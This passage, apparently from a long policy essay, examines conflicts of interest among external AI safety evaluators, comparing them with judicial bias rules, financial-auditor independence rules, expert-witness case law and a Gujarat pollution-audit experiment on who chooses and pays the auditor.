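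### What the automatic rule misses

If METR followed the English rule, an employee who directly owned 100 Anthropic shares would probably have to step aside from reviewing Anthropic's risk report. METR itself could continue the review, even though it would lose work it could not do anywhere else if it fell out with Anthropic. The rule applies to the shareholding, which is the smaller pressure, because that interest is financial and direct.

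Extending the rule to cover access would not help much. Disqualifying a judge works because a colleague without shares can take over the case. If METR stood down because it needed Anthropic's permission, its replacement would need the same permission. The pressure would ease only if the developer could no longer refuse access, or if the evaluator could do its work without access.

The automatic rule and the observer test also don't detect the effect of developers choosing among honest evaluators. Suppose five evaluators are strict, five are lenient, and none has any stake in a developer. If developers mostly give access to the lenient five, the published reports will be too reassuring even though nobody has softened a finding. Each evaluator would pass both tests, because each test is applied to one decision-maker at a time. To detect the problem, a reader would need to know which evaluators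 a developer had turned away and which assessments it had abandoned, and the terms of METR's pilot allowed companies to keep abandoned assessments secret.

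## Independence rules for evaluators, and an experiment on who pays the auditor

In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that each would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, so a company could pick its auditor a month before that committee meets.

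Evaluators, regulators and developers have begun to write rules for arrangements like this. Most limit what an evaluator may own or how a developer may pay it, but still let the developer choose the evaluator. In India, four economists tested how auditors' reports change when someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's rules for outside evaluators are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Developers need not sign the Code. They may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026.

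A developer that signs must have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. An evaluator could meet all these conditions on competence and discretion while earning half its income from the developer. Only the requirement of independence would exclude it, and someone has to judge in each case whether an evaluator is independent.

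The Code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. This rule protects secret test questions, but it would have done little for FrontierMath because OpenAI already owned the problems. The Code also requires developers to give the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, as far as confidentiality allows and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. A developer that wanted its lawyers to approve an evaluator's summary, as OpenAI's lawyers did with METR's, would probably rely on the confidentiality exception.

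According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. To use the second exemption, the developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

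The second exemption resembles the necessity exception in *Dimes*, which let Lord Cottenham sign the enrolment so that judges with no shares could hear the appeal. But under the Code, if no outsider is available, the developer relies on its own tests, and nobody has a larger stake in the result. The developer also has some influence over whether anyone is available. An evaluator with 20 employees may turn down a four-day job that starts next week, and the developer could then report that it had looked and found nobody. The requirement to search early makes this harder, but the AI Office would still need to ask what terms the developer had offered.

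The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. If METR alone refused to let companies leave an assessment unannounced, a developer could take its models to a more obliging evaluator. A shared standard can prevent this if it leads every qualified evaluator to refuse.

### Bans and judgment in financial auditing

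Financial auditors have worked on this problem for much longer, and their rules combine flat bans with a test much like the fair-minded observer test. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, neither an audit firm nor anyone on the audit team may own any shares in the client. The ban also covers team members' spouses and dependants, and other partners in the office that runs the audit.

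This is stricter than the English rule for judges after *Locabail*. An auditor with one share in a large bank could not audit it, however little the audit might affect the share's value. But the accountants' code bans indirect holdings, such as those through a fund the auditor does not control, only if they are large enough to be material. Ben, who had $1,000 in Anthropic through a fund, could probably have stayed on the team.

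If no ban covers a tie, the accountant must ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably agree that he can still do the work. This imaginary person knows what the accountant knew or ought to have known, and has enough experience to understand it, but need not be an accountant. The American rules for auditors of listed companies have the same structure. The Securities and Exchange Commission asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment, and then lists ties that always disqualify an auditor, including direct shareholdings and contingent fees.

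The international code also lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's objectivity. One is self-review, which would cover Gray Swan testing a system protected by its own product. Another is intimidation, which includes a client's threat to dismiss the auditor. A developer's power to end METR's access would fall under intimidation, although English law's automatic rule does not cover that power.

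The table sorts these rules by type, with two from evaluators' own policies.

| Rule | Type |
|---|---|
| Financial auditors may not own shares in a client | Prohibition |
| Financial auditors may not have a material indirect interest in a client | Prohibition, once someone has judged what is material |
| Financial auditors may not accept a contingent fee for an audit | Prohibition |
| A reasonable third party must be able to accept the auditor's independence | Case-by-case judgment |
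| Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome | Prohibition |
| METR reports its remaining conflicts in the assessment concerned | Disclosure to readers |
| EU Code: developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test data without permission | Prohibition |
| EU Code: developers give evaluators' reports to the AI Office | Disclosure to a regulator |
| EU Code: the evaluator must be independent | Case-by-case judgment |
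| EU Code: a developer that cannot find an evaluator must justify going without one | Disclosure, then case-by-case judgment |

The EU Code's prohibition in the table concerns data, while the accountants' prohibitions concern money. A developer who wants to know whether the Code lets it hire an evaluator whose staff own the developer's shares would have to infer the answer from one adjective. The accountants' approach seems better here, because a ban on owning shares is quick to apply and the slower test is needed only for ties that nobody anticipated.

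### What a ban on contingent pay misses

Contingent pay is the easiest arrangement to condemn, and at least one developer has proposed banning it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain kinds of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation.

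The duty to report within 72 hours may matter more than the ban on contingent pay, because it would prevent a developer from keeping the worst findings to itself. The ban would stop bonuses for favourable reports, but evaluators could still hope that such reports would get their contracts renewed.

Research on credit rating agencies suggests that this hope affects judgments even when nobody promises a bonus for a good rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

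### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied a market with the same structure in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants likely to cause serious pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

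The system had several safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and rechecked their qualifications every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

None of this worked well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A plant could shop around for a favourable report and make payment depend on it. Even an auditor who had made no such deal had a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency might bring him work from other plants. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers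 that the reports were unreliable.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
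2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not when.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely his readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

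Average pay in the second year was therefore still 45,000 rupees. The last change made pay contingent on accuracy, so an auditor earned no more for passing a plant than for failing it. A badly worded ban on contingent pay for AI evaluators could forbid useful rewards for accuracy along with harmful rewards for favourable results.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

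### The effect on reports and on pollution

Under the old system, about 29% of the readings that auditors submitted falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. False readings were especially common for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but the back-checks found 59% of them over the limit. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% belonged there. An auditor inventing a reading had reason to put it just under the limit, because it kept the plant out of trouble and still looked plausible.

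The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors still reported airborne particle levels just below the limit at 39% of plants, while the back-checks found such levels at 14%.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports on the two groups of plants and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

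This result supports the old judges' refusal to excuse a decision-maker's interest on the grounds of his good character. It does not show that AI evaluators falsify anything. Auditors in Gujarat often charged less than the cost of the measurements they were supposed to make, and nobody has found anything similar among AI evaluators. An evaluator's staff may also care more about the danger they measure than a pollution auditor does. But a developer or regulator that trusts an evaluator because of its record should ask whether the evaluator built that record under the same incentives it has now.

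About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of plants' readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a utility over 70% of the time when it caught a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. If no regulator acts on unfavourable AI evaluations, making evaluations more honest may also do little to change developers' behaviour.

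Around 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, and the evidence suggests that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. In METR's pilot exercise, the company with the worst safeguards could also opt out.

### Why payment alone cannot take the credit

Each plant in the new system received all four changes, because the sample was too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from plants no longer paying their auditors.

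Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable. Random assignment without back-checks would have left plants free to pay auditors on the side. Without any checking, auditors could have taken higher pay without doing better work.

They have some weaker evidence on two of the parts. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell through the first year, as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. The back-checks may also have had an effect of their own, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after one of their plants was back-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Neither comparison was randomised,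 so something else may have changed at the same time.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of less pollution at $7,300. They observed the reform for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a pool works when the audited companies have to fund it.

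In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. English local government seems to have been an exception, since Westminster City Council did not choose John Magill, the auditor in *Porter v Magill*. One auditor's courage is poor evidence about a system, but finding against the council's leaders would have been harder for Magill if they could have replaced him.

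### Borrowing the Gujarat reforms for AI

Random assignment needs several auditors who can do the same job, so it can't help when only one group is competent. Gujarat had 42 private audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three groups are competent to test a model for biological risks, an official could still draw lots among them, which would stop the developer from picking the most lenient.

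An AI evaluator also has to learn how a developer's systems work, which can take up much of a short assessment. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should have assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. An evaluator assigned by lot for three years could use what it had learned, and the developer could not offer renewal as a reward because the next evaluator would also be chosen by lot.

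Back-checks are harder for AI than for chimneys. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance. If an evaluator finds that a model completes a dangerous task in 12 of 100 attempts and a back-checker finds 15, the difference could easily be chance. If the back-checker finds 40, somebody has probably made a mistake, but nobody can tell who unless both tested the same version with the same settings. The developer would therefore have to keep the tested version available for the back-checker.

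Paying evaluators for accuracy would suit standard tests with numerical scores better than open-ended searches for faults. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker measured the same pollutants at the same places. A safety evaluator may be useful because it finds a fault that nobody else thought to look for, and a bonus for matching a second evaluator's results would discourage it from looking. Open-ended searches need another kind of check, such as asking a second group to reproduce whatever the first one found.

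### A pooled fund or a levy

Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their trade body, would start the fund by bringing its founding members together and providing the first instalment.

Pooled funding makes an evaluator's income depend less on any one developer. In the earlier example of a $1 million contract with one developer, the expected loss from a harsh report was $300,000. If four developers each paid $5 million into a $20 million fund, the fund could give the evaluator the same $1 million. If the offended developer then left and the fund cut every grant equally, the evaluator would lose $250,000. If a harsh report again added 30 percentage points to the risk that the developer leaves, the expected loss would be $75,000.

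The fund's other evaluators bear the rest of the loss, and they may resent their colleague for it. The risk might also be smaller than 30 points, because leaving an industry fund is more noticeable than not renewing a contract.

The larger conflict concerns who runs the fund. Developers compete, but they share an interest in tests that their models can pass. If the Forum's members chose the evaluators, an evaluator known for strictness would offend all its possible clients, whereas before it could still work for those it had not criticised. People with no role in any developer should therefore choose the evaluators, preferably by lot when several are qualified.

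A levy is a compulsory version of the same idea. Developers could not withdraw their money after a bad report, though they could still lobby legislators to cut the rate. American accounting has a partial precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The act created a body to oversee the auditors of listed companies and funded it through a levy on those companies. That levy pays for inspecting auditors' work, but each company still pays for its own audit. An AI levy could also pay for back-checks first, which would cost much less than replacing all the fees that developers pay evaluators.

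The way the levy is calculated can itself create a conflict of interest. If each developer pays 0.1% of its revenue, the fund will lose $2 million when a finding keeps a model off the market and costs its developer $2 billion in sales. A fixed annual charge would avoid this.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer against claims loses money if the developer's model does harm, so it has a reason to want an accurate test before it sells the policy. It could choose and pay the evaluator itself.

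This works only for losses the insurer would have to pay. If a policy covers up to $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $20 billion. So it has little reason to pay for research into how the larger accident might happen, although the public cares about that one most. An insurer competing for a developer's business may also prefer an evaluator that won't deter the developer.

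The insurer can also gain from a worrying report, which helps to justify a higher premium. After an accident, it may want evidence that the developer concealed a danger, so that it can refuse the claim, much as Chubb refused Halliburton's claim by disputing the settlement. An evaluator on a long contract with one insurer would still hope for renewal, so it would have a reason to please the insurer instead of the developer.

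Fire insurers financially supported Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, when it began in Chicago in the 1890s. Manufacturers wanted its approval and could pay for it, so the laboratory later moved to an auditee-pays model, in which it depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

### Government evaluators and the draft SAFE AI Act

Governments could do the testing themselves. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives have circulated as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), these evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent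 verification organisations, so the question of who chooses and pays those organisations would remain.

Of the alternatives, only government testing directly addresses METR's problem, because a law can require developers to give evaluators access. Pooled funding does not stop a developer from refusing access. Government evaluators would also, much like judges, earn salaries that did not depend on their findings.

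The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry that would first have to be built. But under the framework it examined, a government centre would have to evaluate models before release without the power to stop a launch, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A developer might therefore gain by answering the centre's questions slowly.

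The conflict of interest moves from the developer to the government. A government may want its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may buy their models for its own use. An administration could also be embarrassed by a damaging report on a company it has praised, or find one convenient if it has quarrelled with the company. In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said that staff at the government's AI centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. The arrangement had raised concerns about their independence.

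Under the English rule, an official on a fixed salary has no pecuniary interest in the result, whatever his minister prefers. Justice Kirby's distinction between impartiality and independence is more useful here, because the official may approach the tests with an open mind and still depend on people who want a particular answer. English judges have had protection from such dependence since the Act of Settlement of 1701, which stopped the Crown from dismissing them at will. Government evaluators would need similar protection, such as fixed terms and a right to publish their findings without a minister's approval.

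They would also need rules about their next job, since a developer can probably offer several times a civil servant's pay. OpenAI might want to hire an evaluator who has spent two years inside the company. A ban on joining a company for a year or two after examining it would reduce the temptation but make evaluation work less attractive to the few people able to do it.

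## How an AI evaluation differs from a court's judgment

Courts have ruled on the first five cases in this table. The entries for the four evaluators are estimates, and so are the observer entries where the court did not apply the modern test.

| Case | Interest | Disclosed in time? | Automatic rule | Fair-minded observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dimes* | The judge owned shares in the canal company | No | Disqualifies him | Would object |
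| *Locabail* (O'Callaghan's application) | The judge was a director of the bookmaker's landlord | No | Does not apply | Probably would not object |
| *Ebner* (the *Clenae* trial) | The judge inherited 2,400 shares in a very large bank | No | Rejected in Australia; in England the interest would probably be too small | Would not object |
| *Pinochet (No 2)* | The judge chaired Amnesty's charity | No | Disqualifies him | Probably would object |
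| *Halliburton* | The arbitrator took another appointment from Chubb | Not to Halliburton | Does not apply | Would not object by the date of the hearing |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI paid for the problems and owned them | No | Does not apply | Probably would object if Epoch ranked OpenAI against its rivals |
| Gray Swan | Its chief scientist is a director of OpenAI's charity | Yes | Probably bars him from testing OpenAI's models, but not his colleagues | Would object to him, and perhaps to them |
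| Apollo Research | Developers pay it fees | The policy, but not the amounts | Does not apply to a fixed fee | Depends on how much comes from one developer |
| METR | It needs developers' cooperation and uses their free tokens | Yes, but not the tokens' value | Does not apply | Would worry more about omissions than about test results |

Neither the judges in the table nor the arbitrator warned the party who later objected. Most of the evaluators have been more open, but their disclosure achieves less because the readers of an evaluation cannot replace the evaluator. When a judge discloses shares, either side can ask for a different judge.

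### Who decides, and who can object

A judge's order binds the parties, whereas an evaluator usually reports to somebody else, who decides what to do. This is an argument for holding evaluators to a looser rule, since a decision-maker who knows about a conflict can give the report less weight. English courts likewise weigh scientific evidence and need not accept the expert's view. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court quotes a Scottish judge, Lord President Cooper, who said that experts must supply the scientific criteria for testing their conclusions, so that the court can reach its own.

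An evaluator's lack of formal power makes its bias less worrying only if the person who reads the report corrects for that bias. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers increasingly rely on outside evaluations to assess whether their models are safe to deploy. A developer may be able to launch a product by overlooking the faults in a lenient report, whereas a judge gains nothing by overlooking such faults in an expert's report. The evaluator's lack of formal power is therefore little reassurance if only the developer could correct for its bias.

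English law also applies its bias tests to people whose decisions are not final. An adjudicator's decision in a building dispute binds the parties only until a court or an arbitrator settles the matter. The Court of Appeal nevertheless applied the fair-minded observer test to an adjudicator, according to isurv's case summary, *Amec Capital Projects Ltd v Whitefriars City Estates Ltd*.

AI evaluation needs a stricter rule than a court does because of the public's position. Waiver makes sense in court because the litigant who gives up an objection also bears the risk of an unfair decision. A developer that waives an objection to a friendly evaluator bears little of that risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders feel most of the effects of AI systems but have little ability to examine or contest how companies build them. A reader who distrusts a conflicted evaluator can ignore its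 report, but the model will still be on sale, and someone else may use it to attack the reader's bank. A regulator or similar body would need the power to object on the public's behalf to give it anything like a litigant's protection.

A developer also chooses its evaluator and decides what the evaluator will see, while litigants cannot choose their judge. This is another reason to be strict, but recusal doesn't solve the problem if the developer also chooses the replacement, so a rule aimed at this problem has to restrict the developer.

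The best argument for leniency toward conflicted evaluators is that experts are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, says few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with the skill to draw out everything a model can do. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the expertise and data is in the private sector. If only three people understand a danger, excluding one loses a third of the expertise. This is a reason to consult a conflicted specialist, but not to let her decide whether the model is safe.

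### Repeating a test, and how long the result lasts

Rehearing a case does not show whether the first judge was biased, because fair judges can disagree and a biased judge can be right. The seven law lords who reheard Pinochet's appeal also rejected his claim to immunity, but we cannot infer anything about Lord Hoffmann's state of mind from their decision. We can learn more by repeating a test of an AI model. If an independent evaluator runs the same test on the same model and gets a very different score, one of the two tests was flawed.

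This favours a looser rule for results that others can repeat. But to repeat a test, a second evaluator needs the same version of the model and a full record of the first test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says such a record is often difficult to obtain.

Evaluators may also choose the wrong tests to repeat. The Forum says they usually concentrate on those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A lenient evaluator's comfortable pass may look like none of these, so it may go unchecked. It would make sense to choose some tests to repeat because of who ran them.

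Repeating a test exactly can fail to reveal that the original evaluator made too little effort. Suppose an evaluator who owns shares in a developer tests its model on 50 laboratory problems, using simple prompts, and the model solves five. A second evaluator uses the same prompts and gets the same result. A third spends a week writing better prompts, and the model solves 30. The first evaluator reported an accurate number, but only the third test revealed that they had not tried hard enough. The Forum makes a similar distinction between confirming a developer's results and testing its claims by different methods. The latter is usually the better way to check a conflicted evaluator.

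AI systems also change after the report, so an evaluation can go out of date faster than a court order about a canal. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

An evaluation report's short life limits the harm it can do if it is tainted, but also makes it harder to correct in time. The House of Lords set aside Lord Cottenham's order three years after Dimes first asked for it to be discharged. An AI developer could replace its model several times in that period. Evaluators therefore need to settle conflicts of interest before the test begins, which is another reason to prefer rules they can apply quickly.

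Finally, a report can contain facts that remain true whoever found them. A disqualified judge's order loses its force because it depended on his authority, but a working method of defeating a model's safeguards still works if the evaluator who found it had a conflict of interest. If she owned shares in the developer, there is even a reason to take her finding more seriously, because publishing it could cost her money.

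A lack of unfavourable reports can also be revealing. In a 2021 case, Zuber Bux, a doctor, appealed against a tribunal's finding that he had a conflict of interest. He had written medical reports for claimants without disclosing that he was linked by marriage to a law firm involved in the cases. According to the Law Gazette, Mr Justice Mostyn noted there had never been any suggestion that Bux wrote a report unfavourable to a claimant. An AI evaluator's record is worth examining in the same way, though a developer with safe models will naturally receive many good reports.

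### Factortame (No 8): the expert witness as another model

Several of these differences suggest that an evaluator is less like a judge and more like an expert witness, who gives technical evidence to help someone else decide. English law is more tolerant of an expert with an interest in the case than of a judge with one. The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Factortame & Ors v Secretary of State for Transport* (2002).

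In 1988 a British statute removed the boats of about 100 Anglo-Spanish companies from the British register, so they could no longer fish in British waters. The companies proved that this was unlawful and won the right to damages. By then many had gone out of business, and those left had little money to pay anyone to calculate their losses. The calculation was difficult because the missing boats had been the main suppliers to a volatile market, so nobody could look up what their fish would have sold for.

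The accountants Grant Thornton agreed to prepare the claims for 8% of the damages. The firm expected damages of about £25 million, which would have earned it £2 million. Its clients also owed it about £200,000 for earlier work, which it could hope to recover only if the claims succeeded. The firm recognised that this interest prevented it from giving expert evidence, so it engaged an independent accountant and an independent fishing expert, and did the supporting work itself.

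The government objected to the 8% when it had to pay the companies' costs. The Court of Appeal upheld the arrangement and explained when an expert may have an interest in the outcome. In an earlier case, a judge had refused to rely on a tax barrister's evidence in support of a friend from the same chambers, because a reasonable observer might think their friendship had affected his views. The Court of Appeal said the judge was wrong to apply the tribunals' test of apparent bias to a witness, since that test would prevent any employee from giving expert evidence for his employer. The government's own experts in *Factortame* worked for another ministry, and nobody had suggested excluding them.

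The court said that an expert should preferably have no interest in the outcome, but that an interest does not automatically exclude the expert's evidence. The expert's side should disclose the interest as soon as possible. The judge then decides whether to allow the evidence, considering what the alternatives would be without it.

The court was much stricter about contingent fees, and thought a judge would agree to an expert being paid this way only "in a very rare case indeed". An expert often gives an authoritative opinion on the point that decides the case, so an expert's financial interest could do more damage than a lawyer's.

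Grant Thornton's division of labour is a useful precedent for evaluators. People with a stake in the result did the laborious work, while two independent experts gave the opinions. The separation was imperfect because Grant Thornton paid those experts. An evaluator who copied the arrangement should have somebody else pay the independent specialists.

### Toth v Jarman and the weight of a conflicted opinion

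In *Toth v Jarman* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered the death of Wilfred Toth, a five-year-old with a rare disease that affected his blood sugar. His father sued the family doctor for failing to give Wilfred glucose promptly. The trial judge found the doctor negligent but held that Wilfred would have died anyway. The father then argued that one of the experts had failed to disclose a conflict of interest. The expert had belonged to the Cases Committee of the Medical Defence Union, the body defending the doctor.

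The father lost on this point. A law firm's case note, Thompsons' *withdrawal of admission subject to restrictions*, explains that the link did not matter because the committee excluded any member who was an expert in a case from its discussions of that case, and this expert had not been serving on the committee at the time. He should still have disclosed the link. A summary of *Toth v Jarman* quotes the court as adding that when an expert has "a material or significant conflict of interest", a court will probably refuse to act on his evidence or to admit it.

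Litigation Letter's *Expert's conflict of interest* records that the Court of Appeal also suggested that experts should sign a statement about conflicts at the end of their reports. The High Court's later decision in *Rowley v Dunlop & Anor* (2014) gives a simple test of what to disclose. It concerned an accountant whose business partner was a director of a company that would profit if the claim succeeded. The two men had considered whether this was a conflict and decided that it was not. The judge agreed, but said that because they had considered it, there was something to disclose.

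The judge in *Rowley* also sorted experts' ties into three kinds, which the table compares with the ties of evaluators.

| Expert's tie | Usual effect on the evidence | Similar tie for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A financial interest in the outcome | The court rarely admits it | Shares in the developer, or a bonus for a good result |
| A conflicting duty | Depends on the circumstances | A seat on the board of the developer's parent charity |
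| A personal or other connection | The court admits it but may give it less weight | A friend or former colleague at the developer |

The rule for experts is less automatic than the rule for judges, but it usually leads to the same result where money is involved, so an evaluator who owns a lot of shares in a developer gains little by calling herself an expert witness. The expert rule is more helpful to people with looser ties. In *Armchair Passenger Transport Ltd v Helical Bar Plc and Another* (2003), where the proposed expert had once been a senior employee of the defendant, the court said that what matters is the nature and extent of the connection. A former OpenAI employee who has sold her shares could rely on that.

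Giving a conflicted opinion less weight can have a large effect. *EXP v Barker*, a 2017 Court of Appeal case, concerned a woman who had a brain scan in 1999. A specialist, Dr Barker, found nothing wrong. Twelve years later an aneurysm burst and left her seriously disabled. The experts disagreed over whether a competent specialist would have spotted it on the scan. Dr Barker's expert, Dr Molyneux, was eminent in the field, but he had also trained Dr Barker, helped him become a consultant and written a paper with him. Neither man disclosed this. The paper was missing from Molyneux's list of publications, and the full extent of their connection emerged only in cross-examination.

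The trial judge came close to excluding Molyneux's evidence. He admitted it partly because the defence would otherwise have collapsed immediately, and it was too late to find another expert. But he gave it much less weight. He saw some force in Molyneux's reading of the scan and had difficulty choosing between the experts. He said that in a case that depended on such a fine judgment, his confidence in the experts' independence had to play an important part. Dr Barker lost, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision, saying that excluding the evidence altogether would also have been proper.

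The patient had her own expert, a lawyer who could question Molyneux, and a judge to compare the two experts' evidence. Because of these protections, courts can readily admit an expert with a conflict of interest. Most AI evaluations have none of them. If a single evaluator reports that a model is safe, a reader who learns of the evaluator's conflict may trust the report less but has no second opinion to consult. Expert witnesses are therefore a good analogy for AI evaluators only if someone independent can question the evaluator and obtain another opinion.

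### Measuring, giving an opinion and certifying

Evaluators do three different jobs, and each is closer to a different figure in a court.

- An evaluator supplies a measurement: "The model completed seven of the 50 hacking tasks."
- An evaluator gives an opinion: "The model would not be much help to a competent hacker."
- An evaluator certifies a model: "The safeguards meet the required standard, so the developer may release it."

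A person who only supplies measurements resembles a witness of fact. In *British Nuclear Group Sellafield Ltd v Gemeinschaftskernkraftwerk Grohnde GmbH & Anor*, the judge relied completely on Mr Donaldson, a nuclear company's employee, for the facts, but said that as an expert he began with an "inevitable disadvantage" because he worked for one of the parties. An evaluator with a tie to a developer could similarly run a test that someone else had designed and hand over all the results. If she also chose the test's 50 tasks, she would be doing more than supplying measurements, because she could leave out the tasks the model does best.

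An evaluator who gives an opinion is closest to an expert witness. The opinion that a model would not help a competent hacker depends on how good hackers already are and how much help counts as a lot, and two honest specialists could disagree. Because this is a fine judgment, like the one that decided *EXP v Barker*, the evaluator's independence matters much more than it does for the seven tasks.

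Certifying comes closest to judging because a certificate gives a single answer on which everybody acts, whereas readers can accept some parts of an opinion and reject others. In *Magill v. Porter* (2001), the House of Lords considered whether John Magill, Westminster's auditor, should have certified that any money was due. He was not a judge and did not have two litigants before him, but the House tested him for apparent bias as it would have tested a judge. Nobody claimed that he had a financial stake in the result, so the case does not settle whether the automatic rule would apply to a certifier. The reasons for the rule do apply, though, because a certifier makes a decision that people must accept without seeing the evidence.

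Most AI evaluators' certificates have no legal force today, but a certificate can have the same effect without a statute. If a developer's own policy forbids a release until an outside evaluator approves it, the evaluator decides whether the release happens. A practical way to identify a certifier is to ask whether the developer would still have been free to release the model if the evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion. The answer depends on the evaluator's power over the release, whatever the contract calls the work.

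The Frontier Model Forum's categories are less useful here, because its term "confirmation" covers both rerunning a test and reviewing the whole argument that a model is safe. A shareholder could perhaps rerun a test, if someone else could check her results, but she should not review the whole argument.

The jobs can also overlap. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. The person who made the measurements may therefore have to explain them to the person who certifies the model. A witness does the same in court, but that is no reason for the witness to help write the judgment.

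Alice, who owns 100 Anthropic shares, could reasonably collect the measurements if a colleague chooses the test, anyone can rerun it, and the report discloses her holding. Because of her financial interest, an English court would probably not want her expert opinion on whether an Anthropic model is safe, and she certainly should not certify that it is.

### Setting aside a tainted report

When a court sets aside an order, the order stops having legal effect. Most evaluation reports have no legal effect, and no higher court supervises evaluators. An evaluator can withdraw its report, but by then people may have read it, quoted it in a system card or bought the product, and the withdrawal does not show which parts were wrong.

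A better remedy would treat the contents of the report separately. Suppose an evaluator tests a developer's model, and it then emerges that the person who led the work owned $200,000 of the developer's shares. The report contains four kinds of material:

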